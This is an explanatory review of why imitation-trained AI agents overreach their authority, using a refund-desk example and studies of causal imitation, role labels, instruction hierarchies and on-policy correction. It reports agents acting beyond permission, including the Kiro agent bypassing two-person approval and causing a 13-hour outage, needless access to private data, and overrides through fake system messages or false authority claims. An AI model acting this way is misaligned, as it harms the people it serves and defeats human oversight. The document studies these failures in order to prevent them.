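If using an unneeded tool is as bad as leaving out a needed one, the threshold for using a tool is 50%. If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Suppose a customer asks a banking agent to check her balance, and the agent estimates a 15% chance that she also needs her recent transactions. It will retrieve them if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 50%. Vague requests make more tools seem possibly relevant, so more of them pass a low threshold.

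To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote precise, moderately specific and vague versions of requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. All three versions of a request required the same minimum set of tools. On average, seven models each used between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They used almost exactly the necessary number for precise requests and 2.7 times that number for vague ones.

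Because only the wording changed, this is strong evidence that vagueness increases unnecessary access to private data. But the standard is strict. It counts access as necessary only when the user's literal words require it, and some users might welcome the extra information. Zhang, Wan and colleagues don't claim that unnecessary access always harms users or goes against their wishes.

They also present the cost formula as an interpretation, not as a description of how the models work internally. A model could act as if omissions were serious errors because its rewards favored complete answers, or because it learned from helpful employees who looked up more than customers asked for. Vague instructions can therefore explain when a model overreaches without explaining why its threshold for overreaching is so low.

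Changing the temperature had little effect on how many unnecessary tools the models used, which counts slightly against a simple version of policy averaging. Temperature substantially changes the refund clone's behavior because that clone mixes two groups of demonstrators who act differently. A clone of people who nearly all retrieved extra information would be much less sensitive to temperature, so the result doesn't rule out imitation.

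### Access and missing permissions

Sometimes an agent receives a person's authority through a login instead of learning to act as if it had that authority. Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, it bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Narrower access could have prevented the outage regardless of what the model had learned.

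Excessive access makes overreach possible and more damaging, but training and instructions also affect how often it happens. In *OverAct*, agents given more tools used more unnecessary ones, but the increase shrank as the number of tools grew. In AuthorizationBench, the forbidden actions were always possible, yet agents stayed within their authority in about four out of five runs.

The agent may also lack the information it needs to recognize the limits of its authority. *SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of requests, one authorized and one not, that look identical unless the model receives additional information about authorization. The models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs without that information, compared with 13.6% when they had it.

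The same models were much less likely to carry out both requests once they had the information, so missing information explains much of the overreach in this test. It doesn't explain why the models acted instead of asking when they lacked it. They could have learned that habit by imitating people who already knew their own permissions, or by being rewarded for completing requests.

### Learning from another model's overreach

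Developers also train models on runs from other models. A model trained this way could learn by imitation to overreach even if no person with greater authority appeared in its data.

If a developer trained a smaller model on every completed run from AuthorizationBench, 1,209 of the 6,327 demonstrations (19.1%) would include an overreach, almost exactly the rate in the full set. The smaller model could learn to overreach from these examples, but the models it copied had no hidden permission to act as they did.

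When one model learns by copying another, it can be hard to attribute overreach to imitation or rewards alone. The first model might exceed its authority because of its rewards, and the second because it copied the first. A developer who examined only the second model's training would find imitation but miss where the behavior began. Recording the first model's role as demonstrator wouldn't solve the problem, because that role didn't permit the action.

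### Accountability in teams of agents

If models overreach because they lack the accountability that restrains employees, giving one agent clear responsibility might help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied responsibility in groups of agents, but measured unsafe results instead of overreach.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. They tested five Claude models, and every agent in a team used the same model.

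The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's average score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Results from a single agent or a single task therefore don't reliably predict how a team will behave.

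Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. The researchers estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these three behaviors explained:

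| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents' individual decisions more cautious.

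The statistical explanation is less certain than the benefit of a safety lead. The language model that identified the three behaviors in the transcripts could see each program's score, which could have influenced its judgments. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring it to quote evidence. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The team agents mostly failed by staying within their assigned parts of the program and leaving a danger elsewhere alone, so these results don't show that missing accountability causes overreach. The safety lead helped by acting more widely, which it had explicit authority to do. A coder that made the same changes without that authority would have overreached. Companies that try to prevent overreach by telling agents to stay strictly within their assignments could therefore make them more likely to leave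 such dangers alone.

The safety lead also had nothing to lose if it failed. The experiment therefore shows that assigning responsibility and authority together can change a model's behavior even when the model isn't accountable the way an employee is. It does not establish whether models overreach because they copied people who were accountable in ways the models are not.

### How to test the effect of demonstrators' authority

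No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of demonstrators' authority on a model that copies them. In related work, *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) fine-tunes a model on examples with different user permissions, so that it learns to carry out requests the permissions cover and reject others. But these permissions appear in the training examples and belong to the user making the request, whereas this section concerns the hidden permissions of the person whose behavior the model copies.

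Researchers could run a direct test based on the refund desk. They would hire people to answer the same set of refund requests, with the same information and writing instructions. They would randomly give each person either permission to grant refunds above $100 or an instruction to escalate those requests. The transcripts would not mention who had permission.

Authority has to be able to affect what the writers do. If everyone took the same actions regardless of permission, the transcripts would be identical and a clone could learn nothing from the difference. The researchers would therefore train copies of one model on equally large sets of transcripts, changing only the share of writers with permission. If the writers behaved like the staff in the refund example, perfect clones would grant refunds at these rates:

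| Writers with permission | Refunds granted by the clone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% |

Each copy would then handle the same new requests under an instruction to escalate any refund above $100, so issuing a larger one would be an overreach. The instruction would probably make all four copies issue fewer large refunds. But if imitation contributes to overreach, copies trained on more writers with permission should still overreach more often. If all the copies overreach as often as the model did before fine-tuning, these demonstrations are not the cause.

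The researchers could then use reinforcement learning to reward each copy for closing tickets, once with a penalty for unauthorized refunds and once without. If the copies kept their different rates of overreach, the effect of the demonstrations would have persisted through reinforcement learning. If they all converged on a high rate without the penalty and a low rate with it, the reward would have overridden what they learned from the writers.

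## What must the model be told before imitation is safe?

If a clone goes wrong because the record omits its demonstrators' permissions, a company can try adding them to the record. But many omissions are harmless, such as a fact that changed what an employee did without affecting the result. Researchers in causal inference have worked out when an imitator can match a demonstrator's results without seeing everything she saw. Their answer covers only results, though, and an imitator can match those while exceeding its own permissions.

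### When a clone can match the demonstrator's results

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow to each variable it directly affects. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of highway traffic filmed by drones, which can record the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights. A human driver uses the tail light of the car in front to decide how hard to accelerate. The light also affects how good her decision is, since accelerating toward a braking car is dangerous. The diagram therefore has one arrow from the light to her action and another from the light to the outcome.

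In the simplest version, every variable has two possible values and the driver always succeeds. The right action depends on whether the light is on, which can't be inferred from the positions and speeds. In the drone's recordings, she therefore appears to choose between the two actions at random, with equal probability. The clone does the same and succeeds half the time, and no other policy based on the drone's data does better.

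The π-backdoor criterion identifies such cases from the diagram. The first step is to delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining path between the action and the outcome can relate the two other than through the action's effects. The criterion holds if the imitator can see a set of inputs, w, that blocks all these paths. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that an imitator can match the demonstrator's results in every environment that fits the diagram if and only if such a set exists. The imitator does so by ordinary cloning on those inputs, with π(a|w) = P(a|w).

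The reason is clear from how often each outcome y occurs under the demonstrator and under the imitator:

- Demonstrator: P(y) = Σ<sub>w,a</sub> P(w) P(a|w) P(y|a, w)
- Imitator: P(y|do(π)) = Σ<sub>w,a</sub> P(w) π(a|w) P(y|do(a), w)

Cloning makes the middle terms equal, but the last terms are equal only if w blocks the remaining paths. They differ in the highway example because the light is usually on when the driver brakes, while the clone brakes whether or not the light is on.

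Now suppose the light influences the driver but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. She may ease off in response to it out of habit, on a stretch of road where slowing makes no difference. The clone then needs only the positions and speeds. It eases off as often as she did, though on different occasions, and its results are just as good.

An imitator also doesn't need the same senses as the demonstrator. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who responds to car horns and a self-driving car without a microphone. In the paper's simplified version, the traffic in front, behind and to the side determines whether a horn sounds. A car with cameras on all sides can work out when the driver would have heard a horn and match her perfectly. Without the side camera, it succeeds half the time whatever policy it follows.

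Sometimes an imitator does better with fewer inputs. In a simulation based on real highway data, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim gave the imitator an extra input recording whether a car on the left was braking. That car responds to both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. The light and the weather are unrelated, but knowing that the left car braked links them, because if the light was off, bad weather becomes the more likely explanation. Using this input therefore opens a path between the driver's action and the outcome. The total difference between the imitator's outcome probabilities and the driver's was 0.2937 with the input and 0.0018 without it.

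Even when the criterion fails, it may be possible to find a policy that works from the recorded probabilities. In one example, a hidden factor affects both the demonstrator's action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step. The demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time. A clone that copies how often she takes each action succeeds 70% of the time, while an imitator that always takes her less harmful action matches her 82%. The records contain enough information to calculate this in advance. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* covers an extension in which partial knowledge of the demonstrator's goal allows an imitator to outperform her consistently.

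### Several actions in a row

When a task takes several actions, a wrong guess early on can make an imitator fail even if it copies a later action perfectly. Kumor and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden coins. The demonstrator sees the first coin and copies it with her first action. Everyone then learns whether the two coins match, and she reports the answer with her second action. She always succeeds under the example's rules. An imitator can copy her second action exactly but has to guess the first, so it succeeds half the time.

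The sequential criterion checks actions from last to first, assuming at each step that the imitator will take all the later actions. An action passes if the imitator's inputs block the remaining paths to the outcome, or if the action no longer affects the outcome once the later actions are in place. A good later action can therefore make an earlier mistake irrelevant.

The researchers tested this on four diagrams, sampling 10,000 random environments for each. They compared clones that used the inputs chosen by the criterion, all available inputs, or only the inputs the demonstrator had also used. The table shows the average gap between the demonstrator's results and the clone's.

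| Situation | Inputs chosen by the criterion | All inputs | Only the demonstrator's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input is misleading | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| One input helps, though the demonstrator didn't use it | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Only a later action can make up for the first | 0.04% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| No policy is sure to match the demonstrator | Correctly ruled out | 0.19% | 0.19% |

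Neither simple rule for choosing inputs worked in every case. The gaps are tiny, probably because hidden factors rarely matter much in a randomly sampled environment. But the gap is 50 percentage points in the coin example, which the researchers built to exploit the hidden information.

The method requires someone to supply the causal diagram. A company would have to know what influenced its staff before it could check whether the transcripts were enough.

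### Longer tasks

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) applied the sequential criterion to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. Choosing inputs for so many actions at once is impractical, so they assumed that hidden influences last only a few steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout the task. They could then solve a short version of the problem and reuse its solution along the full task.

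In one maze, wind pushes an ant-like robot and also disturbs its compass. The demonstrator can sense which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only the compass. The compass reading is correlated with certain turns in the demonstrations because the wind influences both. The criterion excludes the compass. In the other maze, tremors disturb a humanoid robot's vibration sensor. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

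| Task | Demonstrator | Clone with the misleading sensor | Clone without it | Best new method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The new methods also let the robot practice in the simulator, which helps it recover from small errors that build up over a long task. In the large humanoid maze, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

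Versions with and without the compass did about equally well until the researchers changed how the wind behaved from the demonstrations. A company could therefore test a clone thoroughly under familiar conditions and miss the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the versions without the compass also received a short history of recent steps. The researchers also knew the true causal diagram because they had built the mazes, but a company would not know it.

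### Equal results, different permissions

All of these methods aim to match the demonstrator's results. Suppose the result that matters at the refund desk is whether a deserving customer gets her money. An employee's permission affects whether he pays, but the customer is equally pleased whoever pays her. Permission therefore affects the result only through the action, so the π-backdoor criterion holds. The clone grants 56% of requests, as the staff did, and serves customers equally well, but every refund it grants exceeds its authority.

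The company could instead define the result as whether each refund was authorized. Permission then affects both the action and the result, and the criterion correctly shows that a clone of unlabeled transcripts can't match the staff. But the calculation still assumes the clone has the permissions of whichever employee would have handled each ticket. The staff made unauthorized refunds on 2% of tickets, and under this assumption the clone would make them on 22%. The true figure is 56%, because the clone has no permission on any ticket.

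The company therefore has to do more than reveal the demonstrators' permissions. It also has to give the model its own.

### Adding a role label

A role label tells the model what authority each demonstrator had and what authority the model itself has. During training, each transcript carries a label r that states whether its writer could grant the refund, and the loss becomes −log π(a|x, r). The model then learns the average behavior of each group of staff separately. When the company deploys the model, it sets r to the model's real role, "not allowed". Without labels, as given earlier, the clone refunds 56% of requests, declines 6% and escalates 38%.

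| How the action is chosen | Refunds without labels | Refunds with the label "not allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the clone's probabilities | 56% | 5% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 68% | 0.3% |
| Always take the likeliest action | 100% | 0% |

The label also helps when a customer makes several requests. After mistakenly issuing a refund, the clone waived the late fee 77% of the time without the label but only 5% of the time with it, because with the label its own refund no longer changes its estimate of whose behavior to copy.

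The remaining 5% comes from junior staff who issued refunds without permission. The label specifies whose behavior to predict, and some of that behavior was wrong. Favoring likely actions removes these errors only if they are rare in every kind of ticket. Suppose a twelfth of the tickets came from customers who threatened to close their accounts, and junior staff issued unauthorized refunds on 60% of those tickets and on no others. The overall rate would still be 5%, but a model that always takes the most likely action would refund every customer who made the threat.

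### What the labels require

The labels have to be true at the time of each action. Suppose the company's staff directory is out of date, so that 10% of the tickets from authorized employees carry the label "not allowed". A clone given that label would grant refunds 16% of the time instead of 5%. Temporary permissions are easy to mislabel, because a supervisor may raise someone's limit for one afternoon without telling the people who maintain the directory.

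Restricted staff also have to write enough of the transcripts for the label to be worth learning. When they write 40%, using the label lowers the best possible average loss from 0.86 to 0.27. When they write 1%, it lowers the loss only from 0.38 to 0.32. Their transcripts also have to cover the requests where their limits matter. Many companies send their largest claims straight to senior staff, so the transcripts would contain no example of a junior employee facing a request for $5,000. The model would then learn little from the label about the cases where a mistake costs most.

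The model could also learn to rely on clues other than the label. If every authorized employee signs with a senior job title, the label and the signature always agree in training, so the model could learn to use either. They conflict when the company runs the model through a senior employee's account with the label "not allowed". This is the same problem as the approval note, and the same remedies apply.

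Finally, the human role has to resemble the model's. A junior employee who escalates a ticket can explain it to a colleague and check on it later, but a model with the same spending limit may be unable to do either.

Often no human has held the model's role. The company might allow its model to refund up to $20 and change delivery addresses, a combination it has never given an employee. If it invents the label "AI agent" for this role, the training loss doesn't constrain how the model behaves under that label, because no transcript carries it. The company could instead use the label of a more restricted human role, but the model would then forgo some actions it is allowed to take. It could also replace job titles with the permissions themselves, such as "refund limit: $100". A model trained on transcripts with limits of $0, $100 and $500 has some basis for handling a limit of $20, though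 it may still handle it incorrectly.

The company could infer missing labels from each employee's behavior. Someone who granted 180 of 200 requests for large refunds almost certainly had permission, and someone who granted only 10 almost certainly did not. This works for stable roles, but it misses temporary exceptions and labels employees who routinely broke the rules as having permission.

### Can language models learn to follow a role label?

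The closest tests label the person making a request rather than the demonstrator. The model has to answer if that person has access and refuse if not. These tests measure how well a model can use a label, but not whether labeling demonstrators reduces overreach.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models for two imaginary organizations with 20 roles each. For each request, the training set included two roles with access and two without, one of which didn't exist in the organization. Some models only decided whether to grant access, and others wrote the full answer or refusal.

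The best model overall decided correctly in 90.0% of cases. The best model that wrote full answers scored 79.7% on one dataset and 85.3% on the other. It granted 26.7% and 30.0%, respectively, of the requests it should have refused, too many for a company to rely on it to protect confidential files.

Most models rejected nonexistent roles almost every time, as they had been trained to do, but had more trouble refusing real employees who asked for something above their level. Among the models that only decided on access, the language models refused an average of about 75% of such requests on one dataset and 71% on the other, while smaller text classifiers refused about 65% and 54%. Rejecting unknown roles is a sensible default, but it would also block a legitimate new role, and the researchers didn't study how to add one after training. Models also handled job titles better than numerical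 codes such as "1.2", perhaps because their earlier training had covered some of what a chief executive or a researcher does.

### Labels in training and instructions in the prompt

Training with role labels differs from describing the role in a prompt. Suppose the company trains on unlabeled transcripts and later adds the instruction "You may not grant refunds above $100" to the prompt. The model has never seen that instruction paired with transcripts from staff who had that limit. Any effect depends on its general ability to follow instructions, which has to overcome the habits it learned from the transcripts.

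*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on database questions. It gave each database in two standard collections, Spider and BIRD, four user roles with progressively less access. The model had to write a query if the user could see all the data the query needed, and otherwise refuse. In a third approach, one model wrote the query without knowing the permissions and another model checked it against them. The scores below combine the share of necessary refusals a model made with the share of its refusals that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

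| Model and collection | Permissions in the prompt | Separate check | Fine-tuned with permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.1, Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 3.1, BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The researchers fine-tuned the models only on Spider, and fine-tuning worked best on new Spider questions. On BIRD, whose databases and permissions are more complicated, it lost most of its advantage over a prompt and did much worse than a separate check. The fine-tuned Mistral model let through 19% of the BIRD requests it should have refused, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. This makes it less likely that a model trained on written permissions will handle a new combination correctly, at least with small models and a single training collection.

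Longer lists of permissions made every approach less reliable. On BIRD, the fine-tuned Mistral model's score fell from 0.77 with short lists to 0.55 with long ones, and the best separate check's score fell from 0.90 to 0.69. A company that describes every role in detail may therefore get worse compliance than one that uses a few simple limits.

More recent work gives little reason to rely on prompts. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, built a test of 21,502 questions with permissions for each operation on each column of a database. Stating the permissions in the prompt did not reliably prevent violations, and neither worked examples nor fine-tuning helped much. Some models applied the rules correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke them. The test measures whether a model can avoid writing forbidden queries, and Fei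 and colleagues assume that the database will continue to block them.

At the refund desk, the payment software could do the same job by rejecting large refunds from the model's account. That would stop the payments, but the model could still send a message promising the customer a refund.

### False claims about roles

A role label is useful only if unauthorized people can't change it. Almheiri and colleagues placed the true role in front of each request as ordinary text. Users couldn't edit it, but they could add a claim such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". A small Llama model resisted 70% of these and similar attempts, and 87% after training that included such attempts.

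AI developers address a broader version of this problem by ranking the sources of a model's instructions. In OpenAI's ranking, system messages come first, followed by messages from the application's developer, the user, and tools such as a search engine. The model should follow an instruction only when it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. Developers usually train this ranking into the model, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how models can still give too much weight to the user's request.

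In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini follow the ranking of instructions more reliably. An attacking model wrote messages designed to override a higher-ranked instruction, such as one to keep a PIN secret, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Average compliance rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% when human attackers adapted to the model's replies. The model also got better at resisting fake system messages meant to give the attacker authority, although training hadn't included that attack.

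The training made the model somewhat worse in ordinary conversations. The share of its answers that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training also didn't improve compliance when system and developer messages conflicted, which matters to a company whose instructions come from several departments.

Four ranks may also be too few for a large organization. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tagging each instruction in the prompt with a number, with higher numbers taking priority, so one message can contain instructions of different ranks. The company can then change ranks without retraining the model, but its software would have to remove any tags that customers type themselves.

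Tests of these rankings may not reflect how agents behave at work. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test, supplies the agent's tool calls in advance instead of letting the agent choose them. A model could pass by recognizing the right instruction and still wrongly issue a refund when it has to decide for itself.

A ranking of instructions also resolves only conflicts between them, and can't establish whether someone holds the role they claim. If a customer writes "I'm the regional manager, and I approve this refund", the model needs a higher-ranked source to check the claim against. The company therefore has to state the model's limits in a system message and specify where genuine approvals will appear.

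A model that ignores every claim of authority would fail differently, by rejecting a real manager's approval. Guo and colleagues anticipated this kind of mistake and trained on harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one about a password the system message had labeled as not confidential. Correct handling of such requests rose from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in training, but barely changed on a separate collection, from 91% to 90%.

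## Does correcting the model on its own actions help?

A role label identifies whose permissions apply, but the transcripts still show only situations that people got into. If the model makes a mistake, such as paying a refund it should have escalated, it may enter a situation that no transcript covers. On-policy training lets the model act, then teaches it what to do in the situations that result. This reduces errors that build up over a task and can stop a model from treating its own actions as evidence, but it reduces overreach only if the corrections reflect what the model is allowed to do.

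### How DAgger works

The best-known on-policy method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first imitator on the recordings.
2. The developer runs the imitator and records every situation it reaches.
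3. The expert says what she would do in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds her answers to all the data collected so far.
5. The developer trains a new imitator on the combined data and goes back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the imitator that performed best in validation tests.

In one test, a human expert taught a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Ordinary cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because her laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

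In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a clone that ended up right against one often got stuck. DAgger's imitators got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those situations, and later imitators learned to get free.

### The error bounds

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected total cost, and let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert. Ross and colleagues compare two bounds:

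- Cloning: J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε
- Training on the imitator's own situations: J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

For cloning, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reaches. In the second bound, it is the error rate in situations the imitator reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With enough rounds, DAgger achieves the second bound plus a constant that doesn't grow with T.

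With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, cloning can add a penalty of up to 10. If a mistake adds at most one step's penalty (u = 1), the second bound is only 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bounds to 40 and 0.2. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

At the refund desk, DAgger can teach the model what to do after paying a refund, but this may not get the money back. An unnecessary escalation is easier to recover from, because a colleague can pick up the ticket.

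Both bounds compare the imitator with the expert. If the expert has more authority than the imitator, a perfect copy has an error rate of zero but still exceeds its own authority.

### Whose decision should the label record?

Suppose the company runs its refund clone on new tickets and asks a manager to label them. If the company asks what she would do, she labels 90% of requests as granted and 10% as declined, in line with other authorized staff. If it asks what the model may do, she writes "escalate" on every request above $100. The table shows how often the model would then grant a refund as its first action, assuming each round adds as many tickets as there were original transcripts.

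| Rounds of correction | Labels show what the manager would do | Labels show what the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 28% |
| 4 | 83% | 11% |
| 9 | 87% | 6% |

The first set of labels makes the model worse, even though the manager decides every ticket well. The model learns to escalate from the second set, but slowly, because DAgger keeps the original transcripts in the training data, and they still contain refunds. The company could speed this up by removing those transcripts or relabeling them the way it labeled the second set.

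The manager's knowledge can cause a similar problem. If she labels a ticket with a reply that mentions missing parcels, and the model hasn't seen the delivery history, the model learns to claim knowledge it doesn't have. A better label would tell the model to look up the deliveries or, if it has no access to them, to ask someone who does. The manager therefore has to answer as though she had only the model's information and permissions. The company could help by showing her the ticket as the model sees it, next to a list of what the model may do.

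The labels must also account for approvals. If the model escalates and the manager replies "go ahead", the model may then pay the refund, so the correct label is "escalate" before her reply and "refund" after it. If the company's software saves only the ticket and the final payment, the new data will omit her permission, just as the old transcripts did.

On-policy labels can also cover situations that the transcripts leave out. A model that has just paid a refund without permission should report it, but employees who made that mistake may never have recorded it in the ticket. When the model makes the mistake in training, the manager can label the next step "tell a supervisor".

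### Counterfactual teaching

Correction can also address self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching, in which an expert who can see the hidden context responds to the model's own actions. For the game with the prize and the frog, it works like this:

1. The computer puts the prize in a random box and tells the expert, but not the model, where it is.
2. The model assigns a probability to each box and uses these probabilities to choose one.
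3. The expert says which box she would have opened. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave that box.
4. The model's own choice goes into its history, followed by what it found.

The method is called "counterfactual" because the loss depends on what the expert would have done, while the game continues from the model's own action. The model also learns to predict what it will observe, using the ordinary loss on what actually happens.

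Over many games, the model opens box 1 equally often whether the prize is in box 1 or box 2, so it learns to infer the prize's location from what it finds in the box and not from its own choice of box. Ortega and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way will learn to treat its past actions as interventions.

The procedure resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. As the clone gets better at predicting the expert, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks, but counterfactual teaching remains just as necessary.

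Suppose the company picks correctors for the refund desk at random from its staff, and each one gives the answer that fits her own role. Counterfactual teaching would then stop the model from treating a refund it issued as evidence that it has authority, but the model would still waive late fees as often as the staff do on average. To prevent that, every corrector would have to give the answer that fits the model's role.

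### Why recordings are not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond during training. Suppose the company has only recordings, and in one of them the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize. If the model chooses box 2 while training on this recording, the game can't continue, because the recording doesn't show what was in box 2.

If the company switched to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, the model would still learn the same false lesson. She opened box 2 only when the prize was there, so the model would find a prize whichever box it chose. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the recordings include every possible sequence of events. The developer has to add assumptions about the hidden context, and Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2021 that how to do this was an open problem.

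Those assumptions are easy to meet in the box game because anyone who knows the rules can simulate it. To meet them at the refund desk, the company would have to record or reconstruct who had permission on each ticket.

### Deciding when to follow the teacher

Developers often use a program as the expert because it can answer thousands of questions without taking up a person's time. They may also give it information that the imitator will never have, such as a map, and the imitator then can't follow all of its advice.

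ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues developed to deal with the imitation gap, decides in each situation how much the model should learn from the teacher and how much from rewards. It trains an additional policy, called the auxiliary policy, purely to imitate the teacher from what the model can see. If this policy can't reproduce the teacher's action, the teacher is probably using information the model lacks. The loss is

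w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward loss), where w = e<sup>−αd</sup>

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and α controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d grows. In the example with four doors, the teacher puts all its probability on one unlocked door, while the auxiliary policy gives each of the three unlocked doors a probability of one-third, so d is about 1.1. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is about 1%, so the model learns almost entirely from rewards and can discover that entering the code leads to reward.

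Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR in realistic 3D buildings. When an agent had to reach a given point, it succeeded in 88.2% of tests with ADVISOR, compared with 79.0% for rewards alone, 76.7% for imitation alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. When the agent had to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR did worse than rewards alone, succeeding 29.9% of the time compared with 31.6%.

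ADVISOR can detect missing information but not missing authority. If only senior staff handled the tickets, the auxiliary policy would learn to grant 90% of refunds, as they did. The divergence between the policy and the staff would be zero, so ADVISOR would train the model to imitate them fully. If the tickets came from a mix of staff, the model would rely more on rewards, which would help only if the rewards penalized unauthorized refunds.

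### Teachers that adapt to the student

Another approach is to change the teacher's behavior so that the student can copy it. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains a teacher and a student together. The teacher gets a reward for doing the task and a penalty when its action probabilities differ from the student's, so it learns to avoid situations that the student can't handle.

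In a maze test, the teacher could tell a safe path from lava, but they looked the same to the student. An ordinary teacher took the path through the lava and its students failed, while a teacher with the penalty took a longer route around the maze and its students reached the goal in every test.

The researchers also trained a small drone to fly around pillars. The teachers knew the distance to each pillar, while the students had only a camera with a limited field of view. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time. Students trained by cloning succeeded 5% of the time, and those trained with DAgger succeeded 8% of the time. DAgger corrected the students in situations they had reached themselves, but it couldn't show them pillars outside the camera's view.

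With the new method, students succeeded 46% of the time. The teacher had learned to turn the drone to face the direction of flight, which brought the pillars into view. But most of the improvement came from having the teacher and student share the final layers of their networks. With this change alone, and no penalty, students succeeded 38% of the time. The remaining difference is uncertain because the figures are averages over three training runs. On a second task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, the paper's text and table give different success rates, but the new method did best in both.

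The company could do something similar by asking senior staff to handle some tickets under the model's limits. They would then have to look things up and escalate, and the transcripts would record how they did it. The penalty alone wouldn't achieve this, because it favors actions that are easy to copy, and refunding everyone is very easy to copy.

### Teachers that withhold what they know

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) introduces LEAP, a method that makes a language model the teacher and instructs it to use its extra information without revealing it. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the student might search for a cellphone by opening one drawer after another. When the student fails, the teacher receives a record of the attempt and the phone's location, a desk. The teacher rewrites the student's reasoning, giving desks as a more likely place to look.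 The student trains on these corrections, plays again and receives new ones.

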